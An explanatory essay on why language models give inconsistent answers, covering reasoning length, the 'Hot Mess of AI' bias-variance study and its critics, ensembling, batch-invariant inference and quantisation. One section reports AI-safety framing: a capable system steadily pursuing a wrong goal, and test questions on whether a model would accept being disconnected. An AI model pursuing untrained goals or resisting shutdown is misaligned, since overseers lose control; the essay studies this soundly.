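Setting x = 0 gives 2f(0) + f(1) + f(2) = 0, and setting x = 1 gives f(1) + f(2) = 1/2, so f(0) = −1/4. The model had also tried x = 2 and x = −1, which did not help find the answer.

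The deletions changed accuracy by at most 0.5 percentage points in eight of ten combinations of model and dataset. Both exceptions were on 2WikiMultiHopQA, a set of questions that combine several facts, where Qwen3-4B lost 3.34 points and Ministral-3-8B lost 1.34.

These deletions were much milder than NoThinking. The models were ordinary chat models whose answers ran to hundreds of tokens instead of thousands. In separate tests of the two Qwen3 models on mathematics, the dispensable steps made up only about 6% to 9% of the text. The method also can't identify which steps lead to the answer until the model has reached it. The model wrote the remaining steps with the deleted ones still in its context, so the deleted steps may have helped it find the right approach.

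### The same accuracy with different answers

Consistency can change even if accuracy doesn't. Suppose a model answers four questions, each in two wordings, first with full reasoning and then with short reasoning.

| Question | Correct answer | Full reasoning, wordings 1 and 2 | Short reasoning, wordings 1 and 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 12 and 12 | 12 and 15 |
| 2 | 7 | 7 and 7 | 9 and 7 |
| 3 | 30 | 30 and 30 | 30 and 30 |
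| 4 | 5 | 8 and 8 | 5 and 5 |

The model answers 75% of the questions correctly in each wording, at both reasoning lengths. With full reasoning, it gets question 4 wrong in both wordings but never contradicts itself. With short reasoning, it contradicts itself on two of the four questions.

Accuracy only sets an upper limit on this kind of change. If a model is right 75% of the time before and after some text is removed, up to 25% of its answers could have gone from right to wrong and another 25% from wrong to right, for a total of 50%. At 99% accuracy, the total is at most 2%. So the accuracy figures from Liu and colleagues can't show how many individual answers changed when they deleted steps.

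Real models show this pattern when the wording of a question changes. Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Same Question, Different Answers*, tested 13 models on paraphrased questions with random token sampling turned off. Overall accuracy usually changed by no more than 5 points, but up to 23% of questions switched between right and wrong. On school maths problems, for example, GPT-3.5 was right 80.6% of the time with the original wording and 82.1% when a majority vote across all the wordings decided the answer, but the two methods gave different results on 12.7% of the problems.

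A more accurate model can be less consistent. In *BrainBench* (2026), a test of common-sense reasoning, Claude Haiku 4.5 scored higher than GPT-5.4 on accuracy (74.3% vs. 70.7%) but lower on consistency (58.0% vs. 63.0%).

### When models choose their own length

Researchers imposed the limits on reasoning described so far. The selection claim is about models that could continue but stop, and most studies of models that set their own length report that they reason for too long. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026), a survey, describes models that fail to identify a correct answer when they reach it and keep reasoning. Some do not follow an instruction to answer directly, or discard a correct answer given in the prompt and start reasoning again. When a question lacks necessary information, models often identify the gap early but then speculate at length about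 what the user meant.

More capable models don't seem to be much better at stopping. *Does Your Reasoning Model Implicitly Know When to Stop Thinking?* (2026) measured how far into the reasoning the correct answer first appeared, as a fraction of all the steps. Neither further training nor a stronger model improved this fraction substantially.

Training may be part of the reason. Dinardi and colleagues point out that some common training methods divide the penalty for a wrong answer by the answer's length. A longer wrong answer then gets a smaller penalty per token, so training can favour long reasoning on questions the model is likely to get wrong. The selection claim depends on the opposite pressure.

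Studies disagree somewhat about how much harm the extra reasoning does. *Thinking Past the Answer* (2026) reports that models frequently reach a correct answer and then abandon it as they keep reasoning, especially on questions that aren't multiple choice. *Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments* (2026) found this to be rare. In its test, a model with 1.5 billion parameters continued reasoning four times from each of 379 points at which it would have answered correctly if stopped. The model lost the correct answer in only 1% to 4% of continuations, depending on how the researchers ran the check. The two papers used different models and questions, and *Thinking Past the Answer* compares models with an ideal stopping point that nobody could choose without knowing the answer.

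Models can also abandon approaches too early without saving any computation overall. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) cites work by Wang and colleagues on this "underthinking", in which wrong responses used 225% more tokens than correct ones and switched between lines of thought far more often.

None of these studies tests whether models stop early on questions where more reasoning would have removed a contradiction. Researchers could test this by asking a model related questions with no length limit, collecting the pairs where its answers conflict, and making it reason longer about each question. They would also need to extend the reasoning on pairs whose answers already agree, because extra reasoning can create conflicts, as it did for GPT-5.4 on questions about "all" and "some". If longer reasoning removed many more conflicts than it created, that would be good evidence for the selection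 claim.

So far, the evidence on models that choose how long to reason weighs slightly against that claim, at least for mathematics, where the usual problem is too much reasoning, though these models may still stop too soon on some questions. Yang and colleagues' results partly support the shortage claim. Inconsistency rose when they limited reasoning, but cut-off responses and lower accuracy may account for some of the rise. The optimum claim remains untested here. Following a hint may well be the best a model can do without reasoning, but Yang and colleagues didn't compare it with other strategies under the same limit.

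## Longer reasoning and more variable errors

When Yang and colleagues cut models' reasoning short, the answers became less consistent. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) found in *The Hot Mess of AI* that the longer a model reasons, the more its errors vary from run to run. These findings are compatible because Yang and colleagues imposed the length of the reasoning, while most comparisons in the newer paper are between questions or runs where the model decided how long to reason.

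The paper by Hägele and colleagues comes out of AI safety research and is mainly about how a very capable system would fail. Such a system might steadily pursue a wrong goal, or it might be a "hot mess" whose failures serve no goal and resemble industrial accidents. To distinguish these possibilities, the researchers ran models many times on the same tasks and checked whether each model failed the same way every time.

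### Bias, variance and their ratio

Suppose a model answers one question many times and is right a fraction p of the time. Give each right answer a score of 1 and each wrong answer a score of 0, and let the error be the average squared distance from 1. This error has two parts:

error = bias² + variance

The bias is the distance between the average score, p, and the target, so it is 1 − p. The variance is the average squared distance between the individual scores and their own average, which comes to p(1 − p). Together, bias² and variance add up to 1 − p, the ordinary error rate. Hägele and colleagues call variance's share of the error "error-incoherence". For this one question it is

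p(1 − p) / (1 − p) = p

So error-incoherence is the same number as accuracy, and it rises as the model improves.

| Accuracy | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence | Chance that two replies differ, one right and one wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.81 | 0.09 | 0.10 | 18% |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 50% |
| 90% | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.90 | 18% |
| 99% | 0.0001 | 0.0099 | 0.99 | 2% |

When a model's accuracy improves from 10% to 90%, its variance is the same, but its error-incoherence rises from 0.1 to 0.9. At 99% accuracy, the model almost never contradicts itself, yet its error-incoherence is even higher.

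For a set of questions, Hägele and colleagues add up the variances and divide by the sum of the errors. Questions that the model always gets right add nothing to either sum, and questions that it always gets wrong add only to the errors. The ratio measures what a model's errors look like, separate from how many it makes, as the researchers intended, but it doesn't measure how often a model contradicts itself.

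They scored coding tasks with squared error, as in the table. For multiple-choice questions they mainly used cross-entropy. When a model replies with a single letter, that letter counts as a probability of 1 and the others as 0. The logarithm of 0 is infinite, so they replace 0 with about 10⁻¹², and each wrong reply then adds about 27.6 to the loss. Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues (2026), in *An Investigation of Model Coherence*, worked out that error-incoherence on one question is then roughly

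(1 − m) / (1 − p)

where m is how often the model gives its most common answer. If that answer is the right one, m equals p and the ratio is about 1, however rarely the model strays from it. A model that is right eight times out of nine therefore scores 1.0, and one that gives the same wrong answer eight times out of nine scores 0.125. A model that spreads nine replies evenly over three options scores 0.94, slightly less than the one that is nearly always right.

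### Questions and runs that take longer

The models were Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the open Qwen3 family. All were current in the summer of 2025, when most of the research took place, but are well behind today's models. The four kinds of task were graduate-level science questions (GPQA), general-knowledge questions (MMLU), 500 real software problems with automatic tests (SWE-bench), and questions about safety-related attitudes, such as whether the model would accept being disconnected. Each model did each task at least 30 times. The 30 runs on GPQA and MMLU used ten different sets of worked examples in the prompt, with three runs per set, so part of the variance comes from changes to the prompt.

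Hägele and colleagues sorted the questions into equal groups by how long a model reasoned about them on average. Error-incoherence generally rose with the length of the reasoning, and on SWE-bench it rose with the number of actions the model took. On one question about being disconnected, Sonnet 4 switched between the two options on almost every run, but the researchers chose that example for its unusually high variance.

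Models reason longer about harder questions, which could explain the trend. One commenter made this point under *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, a critique by RobertM on the forum LessWrong. The commenter argued that harder tasks lead to more mistakes, so variance's share of the error must grow unless steady pursuit of a wrong goal grows too. But this argument treats all ordinary mistakes as variance. A model can make the same mistake on a hard question every time, which counts as bias.

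Difficulty could still distort the comparison through faulty answer keys. A good model makes few errors on easy questions, so a larger share of those errors may come from questions with a faulty key, which the model gets "wrong" every time. That would make errors on easy questions look more systematic than they are. Hägele and colleagues assume that their data have no such questions.

Their better test compares runs on the same question, splitting them at the median length. The longer runs had clearly higher error-incoherence, though the two groups were about equally accurate, so the ratio's link with accuracy can't easily explain the difference. For example, suppose there are two questions. The short runs always get the first right and always get the second wrong in the same way, while the long runs get each right half the time. Both groups are 50% accurate, but only the long runs' answers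 to the same question vary. Under squared error, error-incoherence is 0.5 for the long runs and 0 for the short runs.

Another LessWrong critic accepted the correlation but doubted that it reveals anything about the models. For many questions, a short argument can make only one or two of the options look plausible, while a long one can make more of them look plausible. Longer runs would then end in more varied answers whichever model wrote them. The experiment doesn't rule this out, because it sorts runs by length after they finish.

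### Larger models

To study the effect of model size, Hägele and colleagues grouped MMLU questions by how long the largest Qwen3 model, with 32 billion parameters, reasoned about them. Larger models were more accurate in every group. Error-incoherence fell with size on the easy questions but stayed level or rose on the hardest, a trend they call noisy. On the hardest MMLU questions, it also rose with size for Google's Gemma 3 models but not for Meta's Llama 3 models.

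RobertM objected that the paper gives too much weight to the hardest group. In four of the five groups, error-incoherence fell as Gemma 3 models grew, and he thought the increases for Qwen3 looked like noise.

Graham and colleagues also analyzed the same data in four other ways. On the hardest fifth of the MMLU questions, they measured how spread out a model's answers were, how often two replies to a question disagreed, how often a reply differed from the model's most common answer, and how often the model got a question wrong that it usually got right. All four measures were lower for the largest model than for the smallest in each of the three families, including the two in which the largest model had higher error-incoherence. The same was true on GPQA.

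An invented example shows how this can happen. A small and a large model each answer ten questions ten times.

| | Small model | Large model |
|---|---|---|
| Five of the questions | Same wrong answer every time | Right 9 times out of 10 |
| The other five | Right 7 times out of 10 | Right 9 times out of 10 |
| Wrong replies | 65 | 10 |
| Replies that differ from the most common answer | 15 | 10 |
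| Error-incoherence (cross-entropy version) | 15/65 ≈ 0.23 | 10/10 = 1 |

The large model is more accurate and contradicts itself less. Its error-incoherence is higher only because it no longer makes the systematic errors. So in Graham and colleagues' results, larger models were more consistent, even on the questions where error-incoherence rose.

The paper's other evidence on size comes from transformers with 47,000 to 5 million parameters. These networks learned to imitate an algorithm that moves in small steps towards the lowest point of a bowl-shaped function in four dimensions. Each network then took 2,048 steps of its own from each of 4,096 starting points. Bias fell much faster than variance as network size increased. Hägele and colleagues conclude that networks learn the right target before they learn to reach it reliably.

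This variance, though, measures how far apart the paths from different starting points end, not how much repeated runs disagree. The networks always chose the most probable token, so the same starting point should lead to the same path every time. Some of the smaller networks also got stuck partway, which kept their variance down.

### Long by choice and long by request

Hägele and colleagues directly tested whether models are more consistent when they reason less, as the within-question comparison might suggest, by changing only the reasoning budget on GPQA. They used the low, medium and high settings of OpenAI's models and budgets of about 1,000 to 16,000 tokens for Sonnet 4. Larger budgets improved accuracy and slightly reduced error-incoherence for every model except Sonnet 4. Because higher accuracy tends to raise error-incoherence, consistency may have improved more than these figures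 indicate.

Runs that happened to be long had more varied errors, but asking for longer runs made errors slightly less varied. Both can be true because a model may write more on runs where it is already having difficulty. This possibility also limits what can be concluded from Dinardi and colleagues' comparison of short and long attempts.

For example, a model might find a direct solution in 2,000 tokens on half its runs and always reach the same answer. On the other half, it might start badly, try several approaches over 8,000 tokens, and reach answers that vary. The longer runs would then be less consistent, but a larger budget could still help by giving the model enough tokens to find its mistake when it starts badly.

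This explanation fits the data, but nobody has confirmed it, and OpenAI and Anthropic don't publish how their budget settings work. Hägele and colleagues suspect that larger budgets lead to more backtracking and error correction. As a sign of this, they counted how often Qwen3 wrote "Wait" in its reasoning, and found no clear relation with error-incoherence on GPQA and a positive one on MMLU. In an experiment they cite, Ghosal and colleagues lengthened the reasoning by inserting "Wait", which made the outputs more variable. Extra text apparently doesn't help by itself, and it matters whether the model uses it to correct errors.

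Long reasoning can go wrong partly because mistakes build on each other. *FoE* (2026) represents a chain of thought as a "forest of errors", where each error is either a new root or grows out of an earlier one. New roots are most likely when the model's uncertainty about its next token is high and fluctuates a lot. According to the paper's full title, the first solution a reasoning model reaches is the best.

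### When more reasoning makes answers worse

Several of the same researchers had already looked for tasks on which longer reasoning hurts performance. In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) varied the length of reasoning in both ways. In the "controlled" setup, they asked for more reasoning with prompts such as "think harder" and a token budget. In the "natural" setup, they didn't specify a length, took five responses to each question, and ranked them by length.

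The simplest task is to count two things. In the prompt, you have an apple and an orange, and a friend tells you in a riddle that there is a 61% probability that they are a Red Delicious and a Navel. You have to work out how many fruits you have. The answer is always 2. With little or no reasoning, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 was almost always right. As it reasoned for longer, its accuracy fell to between 85% and 90%. When the distraction was computer code instead of a riddle, accuracy fell to about 80% in the controlled setup.

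The experiment measured accuracy, but these errors must also have made the model less consistent, unless they all fell on the same few questions. If Opus 4 had an 85% chance of answering each question correctly, two replies to the same question would conflict at least 26% of the time, whereas with almost no reasoning they would nearly always agree.

The effect depends a lot on the model and the task. OpenAI's o3 stayed fairly stable on the riddles, and it became more accurate on the code when asked to reason longer. DeepSeek-R1's accuracy on questions with five riddles dropped from 70% for its shortest responses to 30% for its longest, but it didn't drop like this when the model was asked to reason longer. R1 therefore probably wrote more when it had already made a mistake. Opus 4 got worse both when it reasoned longer unprompted and when it was asked to, so the extra reasoning probably did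 cause errors in that model, although a prompt to "think harder" may change more than length.

Gema and colleagues found other ways for long reasoning to fail. When models predicted students' grades from facts about the students' lives, longer reasoning shifted the models from sensible assumptions to plausible but irrelevant details. A few worked examples in the prompt largely corrected this. All the models also tended to do worse on logic puzzles with many clues as they reasoned for longer. But long reasoning did no harm on four standard sets of arithmetic problems. Gema and colleagues built their tasks to expose the problem, so the results show that it exists but not how often it affects ordinary use.

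### Paying for repeated answers

Ensembling, which means running the model several times and combining the results, is a more reliable way to use computation to improve consistency. Hägele and colleagues collected 320 answers from o4-mini to every GPQA question, each giving a probability for every option. They averaged the probabilities over groups of E answers, for E up to 32, and measured how much the averages differed between groups. Under squared error, the variance fell in proportion to 1/E and the bias stayed the same.

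That result follows from statistics whenever the answers are independent, so we learn little from it about o4-mini in particular. It is useful for estimating how many tokens are needed to reduce variance. Halving the variance takes twice as many tokens, and cutting it to a tenth takes ten times as many. If bias² and variance are both 0.10 for a single answer, error-incoherence is 50% with one answer, 20% with four, and about 3% with 32.

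The same example shows when to stop paying. Suppose that each extra answer is worth buying only if it reduces the error by at least λ. The total to minimise is

0.10 + 0.10/E + λE

and the lowest total is at E = √(0.10/λ). If λ is 0.001, the best number of answers is ten, which leaves a variance of 0.01. Someone who pays for consistency in this way should therefore accept some inconsistency, and more of it as tokens become more expensive. This is only the best choice for someone limited to ensembling. A model with better reasoning might achieve the same consistency with fewer tokens.

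Ensembling also makes answers more consistent whether they are right or wrong. Suppose a model chooses between two options and is right 80% of the time on one question and 20% of the time on another. Two single replies to either question agree 68% of the time. Taking a majority vote of five replies uses five times as much computation and raises the agreement between two such votes to 89%. The vote is right 94% of the time on the first question but only 6% of the time on the second.

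Ensembling is also hard to use when a model acts instead of answering. Software can average ten answers to a science question, but it can't send ten versions of an email and keep the average. Hägele and colleagues make this point about actions in the world generally, since nobody can reset the situation after each attempt. They argue that variance builds up over a long series of actions unless something corrects it.

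### The argument over the word "incoherence"

RobertM mainly objects to the paper calling its ratio "incoherence". Most people would call someone incoherent if their beliefs or actions didn't fit together, but the paper's ratio is high even for a model that makes very few errors, provided those errors vary. RobertM imagines a model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001, which would score close to 1, and asks why that should reassure anyone that it won't pursue a harmful goal. By the same measure, a broken model that always gives the same output counts as perfectly coherent.

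In a reply under *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, one of the researchers agreed that the word "incoherence" had caused confusion and suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more exact term. Another reply included an apology for parts of the accompanying blog post, which the researchers had written much more hastily than the paper. Hägele and colleagues later revised the paper's abstract to say that "error-incoherence", rather than "incoherence", changes with model scale. They also revised the blog post, which now calls the findings "a piece of evidence" about how future systems will fail, instead of just "evidence".

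They stood by their main claims. They agreed that the imaginary model would be safer, because any goal it pursued that nobody had trained into it would vary from run to run. They also said that AI companies work hard to reduce errors overall but do not really target the balance between bias and variance, so measurements are needed to find out what the remaining errors look like. On size, they claimed only that smarter models are not reliably less incoherent in their errors, which is a weaker claim than saying they are more incoherent.

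The definition also doesn't cover contradictions that never vary. A model whose forecasts for rain and no rain always add up to 110% contradicts itself, even when repeated runs give identical forecasts. *Latent Coherence* (2026), which tests whether models' probabilities fit together, uses the terms in almost the opposite way. It calls variation between wordings "instability" and keeps "incoherence" for conflicts that persist under every wording.

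Models whose forecasts contradict each other more also tend to be less accurate. *Dutch Books for Language Models* (2026) had 15 models make one-day stock forecasts and calculated how much a trader could gain by betting against the contradictions. The gain was about 100 times larger for the worst model than for the best. Rankings by this gain and by Brier score, a measure of forecast accuracy, had a correlation of 0.91. But the Brier scores were close together, and only 32 of the 105 differences between pairs of models were statistically clear. The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of model size or reasoning.

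One LessWrong critic also objects that the ratio mixes failures with three different causes. A model may read an important instruction early in a long task and lose track of it thousands of tokens later. It may never look for information that was one question or one search away. Or it may take everything into account and still choose badly because its training didn't prepare it for that situation. The critic predicts, but has not yet shown, that the first kind accounts for most of the variance in long runs, and suggests testing this by repeating the instruction just before the decision. If that changed the behaviour, the scarce resource would be the model's use of its context, not the number of reasoning tokens.

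### Variation with nothing in short supply

Models can also give different answers for reasons unrelated to resources. Graham and colleagues suggest that a question may be ambiguous, so different runs interpret it differently, or that the model may be indifferent between the options but have to choose one. They cite an experiment by Khan and colleagues in which GPT-4o chose a neutral option in every comparison once the researchers made one available.

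To rule out both causes, Graham and colleagues wrote 175 short, clear questions with high stakes or an obvious right answer, such as whether it is fine to drive after four beers. They asked each model every question 20 times, and another model grouped the replies by position, counting two positions as different only if no single speaker could sincerely hold both. Sixteen standard OpenAI and Anthropic models averaged about 1.06 positions per question, where 1 is perfect agreement. These models mostly ran with reasoning off or set low, so they didn't need long reasoning to be consistent on easy questions like these.

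The researchers then tested versions of GPT-4.1 further trained on narrow data, such as code with hidden security flaws. The version trained on insecure code took about 2.4 positions per question. When asked who it was, it gave five incompatible identities in 20 replies, while the original GPT-4.1 took the same position every time. The two versions were trained differently but, as far as anyone outside OpenAI knows, have the same number of layers and parameters.

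That version also did 16 percentage points worse at school mathematics, so a general loss of ability may explain part of its inconsistency. Other retrained versions lost no mathematical ability but still contradicted themselves more than GPT-4.1 did. Mixing in an equal amount of ordinary training data brought consistency back to normal in two versions trained on politically slanted answers about economics. Changes in training data can therefore make contradictions appear or disappear while the network stays the same size.

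The budget and ensembling tests support the shortage claim, since models with more computation gave somewhat less varied answers. The largest models in three families were also more consistent than the smallest, which supports the claim too. But Opus 4 became less accurate at counting fruit when it reasoned for longer, so adding computation doesn't always help. The only support for the optimum claim is the calculation about ensembling, in which a limited budget makes some inconsistency worth accepting. The evidence slightly weakens the selection claim, because models wrote more on the questions and runs where their errors varied most. One would expect them to write less if they were contradicting themselves to save tokens.

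## Making the same prompt give the same answer

Ensembling takes many extra tokens, so removing the randomness seems simpler. At a temperature of 0, the software always picks the most probable token. Even then, the same model often gives different replies to the same prompt because of the way computers add numbers. Engineers can fix this, but the fix makes the model run more slowly.

### Rounding and the order of addition

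A computer keeps a limited number of digits and rounds after each step. Suppose it keeps three significant digits and has to add 1000, 4 and 4. The result depends on where it starts:

(1000 + 4) + 4 = 1000 + 4 = 1000

1000 + (4 + 4) = 1000 + 8 = 1010

In the first line, 1004 rounds to 1000 twice, so both 4s disappear. In the second, 1008 rounds to 1010. Real computers keep more digits, but a forward pass of a large model involves billions of additions.

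In September 2025, the AI company Thinking Machines published the best-known account of how this affects language models, *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*. The article includes an example with eight numbers whose exact sum is zero. Adding them in 10,000 random orders gave 102 different results, all extremely close to zero.

Thinking Machines argue that a language model's typical forward pass contains no operations that add up results in whatever order the cores of a graphics processor (GPU) finish. They therefore reject the popular explanation that the order of addition changes because cores finish at different times. Repeating one matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a GPU gives identical results down to the last bit.

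The order changes because a server processes many users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch depends on how busy the server is. The programs that do the arithmetic on a GPU, called kernels, divide up each sum in whatever way is fastest for that batch size. *CoRun* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with four numbers, a, b, c and d. If there is only one request, the kernel splits the sum between two processors and calculates (a + b) + (c + d). If there are four requests, both processors are already busy, so one of them adds all four numbers from left to right. With the numbers 1000, 4, 4 and 4, and each result rounded to three significant digits, the first method gives 1010 and the second gives 1000.

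Other users' text doesn't enter the calculation, and some changes in batch size don't affect the output either. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) found groups of batch sizes that gave identical outputs during text generation, though these groups became rarer as the text got longer.

### Eighty versions of one biography

Thinking Machines sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to a 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 model 1,000 times at temperature 0, generating 1,000 tokens each time. The model produced 80 different replies. The most common one appeared 78 times, so two replies picked at random would match word for word at most about 8% of the time.

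All 1,000 replies were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 of them gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and the other 8 gave it as "New York City". Rounding usually doesn't change which token is chosen, because the most probable token is much more probable than the next one. But if two tokens are almost tied, a tiny change can reverse their order, and the rest of the reply can then differ too.

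In *LLM-42*, Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) saw the same pattern in a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B. They ran 350 requests one at a time, then again on a server that batched them. The two replies to a request typically matched for hundreds of tokens, and some matched for all 512. After the first difference, though, most pairs differed again almost immediately.

These experiments count different texts, which is a much stricter test than counting contradictions. Both versions of Feynman's birthplace are correct, for example, because Queens is part of New York City. The variation can affect scores as well as wording. Zhao and colleagues cite a study by Atıl and colleagues in which the best and worst outcomes of supposedly deterministic runs differed by up to 70%. The models ran on companies' own servers, where outsiders can't see what else changed, so they can't easily tell how much of the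 difference came from batching.

### What repeatability costs

Batch-invariant kernels solve this by adding the numbers for each request in the same order whatever the batch size. The hardest operation to make batch-invariant is attention, in which a model combines information from earlier tokens. To keep the processors busy, an ordinary kernel might divide 1,000 earlier tokens into four pieces of 250 in one batch and into fewer pieces in another. A batch-invariant kernel keeps the piece size constant. If that size is 256, it always divides the 1,000 tokens into three pieces of 256 and one of 232.

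With these kernels, all 1,000 of the Feynman replies were identical. To measure the slowdown, Thinking Machines had an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model write 1,000 short replies on one GPU. This took 26 seconds with the normal kernels, 55 seconds with the first batch-invariant version, and 42 seconds after they improved the attention kernel.

The two main open-source libraries for running language models on servers, vLLM and SGLang, have since added batch-invariant modes. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) gives the SGLang developers' own timings. The table compares these with the original test and two measurements published in 2026. A figure of 2 means the same work takes twice as long.

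| Source | Library | Work | Time compared with normal mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thinking Machines | vLLM | 1,000 short replies | 1.6 |
| LMSYS | SGLang | 256 requests, at three lengths | 1.24 to 1.55 |
| Gond and colleagues | SGLang | 4,096 requests, in eight tests | 1.3 to 1.6 |
| Zhao and colleagues | vLLM | 300 requests with realistic lengths | 3.4 |

In the last row, the server finished in 37 seconds in normal mode and 124 seconds in batch-invariant mode. At that ratio, an operator would need more than three times as many GPUs to handle the same traffic. Zhao and colleagues used a model about 30 times larger and a much heavier load, so their result doesn't show that vLLM's mode got slower after 2025. Zhao's and Gond's teams were also both promoting rival methods, so they had a reason to pick tests in which the existing modes do badly.

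Waiting times can grow by more than these ratios when a server is busy. In tests by Gond and colleagues, SGLang's deterministic mode raised the median time to complete a request from 2.15 to 4.64 seconds at 12 requests per second, and from 2.84 to 10.6 seconds at 18 requests per second. A slower server takes longer to clear its queue, so later requests wait longer too.

These modes don't always make the results fully repeatable. Qin, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Vosti*, ran newer versions of both libraries and checked whether the model's raw scores for every token in its vocabulary were identical to the last bit. For Llama 3.1 8B, changing the batch left the scores unchanged in 177 of 296 comparisons in vLLM's normal mode, and in all 296 in its batch-invariant mode. For Google's Gemma 3 4B, the figures were 70 and 193. SGLang's deterministic mode also failed some of the Gemma comparisons.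 One reason is that Gemma uses a type of attention that covers only a limited stretch of earlier text, and some kernels choose how to compute it based on the longest request in the batch. The test is very strict, and most of the mismatches may never have changed a token.

### Paying only for the close calls

A server in batch-invariant mode uses slow kernels for every token, although most tokens would have been the same with faster ones. Several methods avoid some of this waste.

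LLM-42, by Gond and colleagues, generates text with the normal kernels and then checks it in blocks. The check uses a fixed batch size, so it always adds numbers in the same order. If a token fails the check, the system discards everything after the last matching token and continues from there. More than half of the requests needed no corrections. In one test, only 1 of 11 simultaneous requests had to be repeatable. SGLang's deterministic mode slowed down all 11, and output fell from 931 to about 415 tokens per second, compared with 911 for LLM-42.

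*MarginGate* (2026) goes further and checks only the tokens where the two leading candidates have close scores. If the places where replies diverge were known in advance, fewer than 2.4 repairs per reply would make the replies repeatable, but finding those places takes more computation than the repairs.

Another approach keeps the fast kernels and controls the batches. CoRun, a system by Zhao and colleagues, processes each prompt separately and then pads every batch to the same size with dummy requests. It generated between 15% and 324% more text per second than vLLM's batch-invariant mode. However, the padding wastes a lot of computation when the server has few requests. With a single active request, CoRun was slower than vLLM's mode when batches were padded to more than 64.

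Better kernels might greatly reduce the overhead of repeatability. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the developers' report on a Chinese language model, describes two kernels for different situations that add numbers in the same order. It calls the overhead of batch-invariant text generation negligible, though this is the developers' assessment of their own system. *Detent* (2026), which makes the choice between kernels independent of the batch, claims "near-stock speed" in its full title. So a ratio of 3.4 reflects how well engineers have optimised one library for one model, and nobody has shown that repeatability must add anywhere near that much overhead.

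### Who wants identical answers

vLLM and SGLang both leave batch-invariant mode off by default. vLLM's documentation page, *Batch Invariance*, still describes the feature as beta. LMSYS recommended the SGLang mode mainly for debugging and reproducibility. Someone who asks a chatbot about Feynman has little reason to care which of 80 similar biographies they get, or to wait longer so that it is always the same one.

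Training is a better reason to spend extra computation on identical arithmetic. In reinforcement learning, one program runs the model to write answers, and another adjusts the model's parameters depending on how good the answers were. If the two programs round differently, they calculate slightly different probabilities for the same tokens. In an experiment by Thinking Machines on maths problems, the model's performance collapsed partway through training when nothing corrected for this mismatch. Training went smoothly when the two programs matched exactly, but also when a statistical correction was used and the mismatch was left in place, so identical arithmetic was not the only solution.

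### Fewer bits per parameter

In work by Yuan and colleagues, which Zhao and colleagues cite, doing the additions with more digits also made outputs vary less, though it didn't stop the variation completely. Operators usually want less precision, because fewer digits take up less memory.

Quantisation means storing a network's numbers, usually its parameters, with fewer bits. Going from 16 bits to 4 reduces the number of values each one can take from 65,536 to 16. If those 16 values run from −0.8 to 0.7 in steps of 0.1, a parameter of 0.234 becomes 0.2 and one of 0.26 becomes 0.3. Practical methods use separate steps for each small group of parameters, which makes the rounding errors smaller.

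Engineers normally round the parameters once, before anyone uses the model, so rounding doesn't make the model less repeatable. But the rounded model may give different answers from the original. A user could notice this if a company replaces one with the other, or runs both on different servers under the same name.

As with shortened reasoning, overall accuracy can hide answers that change from right to wrong or from wrong to right, which researchers call flips. In a hypothetical example, the original model gets 700 of 1,000 questions right.

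| Compressed copy | Right to wrong | Wrong to right | Accuracy | Flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 5 | 70% | 1% |
| B | 40 | 40 | 70% | 8% |
| C | 90 | 50 | 66% | 14% |

Copies A and B have the same accuracy as the original, but B disagrees with it eight times as often as A does. These figures don't count the questions where the original and the copy give different wrong answers.

*Accuracy is Not All You Need* (2024) found this pattern across many models, tasks and compression methods. In most cases accuracy changed by no more than 1%, yet every quantisation method except one 8-bit method caused a significant number of flips. Easier tasks had fewer flips, and larger models typically did too. Llama 2 70B, a large open model from 2023, still had flip rates of 3% to 8% when quantised to 4 bits. Removing parameters had a similar effect. Answers from Llama 2 13B flipped before its accuracy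 changed.

Those percentages come from old models and old compression methods, but later studies found the same problem. *One Model, Two Precisions* (2026) describes work by Rababah and colleagues that compared models with copies quantised to between 8 and 2 bits. Even moderate quantisation changed the models' behaviour while accuracy looked unaffected. Another study covered 802 compressed or otherwise altered copies of 19 models. According to *Sirius-Tiamat* (2026), it found that the share of changed answers was close to the average "total variation", the amount of probability a copy moves from some options to others.

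A simple case shows why these two numbers might be similar. Suppose every question has two options, and the original model's probability for the first is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across the questions. Quantisation then raises that probability by 0.03. The preferred option changes only if the probability was between 0.47 and 0.50, which is true for 3% of questions. Real models give many of their answers a probability close to 1, so the two numbers won't match as closely. But the example suggests that quantisation, like batching, mostly changes answers where the model gave the options almost equal probability. Similarly, *One Model, Two Precisions* cites a finding by Proskurina and colleagues that 4-bit quantisation reduced confidence in the right answer disproportionately where the original model's confidence was already low.

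Batching can also make quantisation look worse than it is. If a compressed copy gives different answers from the original on 5% of questions, but the original's own answers differ on 1% when the batches change, compression can't explain the whole 5%. *Sirius-Tiamat* cites a study by Blagojevich and Sunderland that allows for this by reporting only the flips beyond those caused by changes of software, restarts and batches. Many comparisons of accuracy before and after compression wouldn't reveal either kind of flip.

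### Repeatable answers can still conflict

Batch-invariant kernels only ensure that the same calculation gives the same result. If a model calls a mushroom edible when a question is worded one way and poisonous when it is worded another way, it will do so every time with these kernels. They also don't correct false answers.

Repeatability also depends on keeping other things fixed. SGLang's *Deterministic Inference*, another documentation page, explains how to get repeatable replies at temperatures above 0 by setting a "seed", a number that determines the software's random choices. The same seed always gives the same reply, but a model that gives yes and no almost equal probability would answer yes with some seeds and no with others. CoRun's guarantee also doesn't cover changes of hardware, software version or number format.

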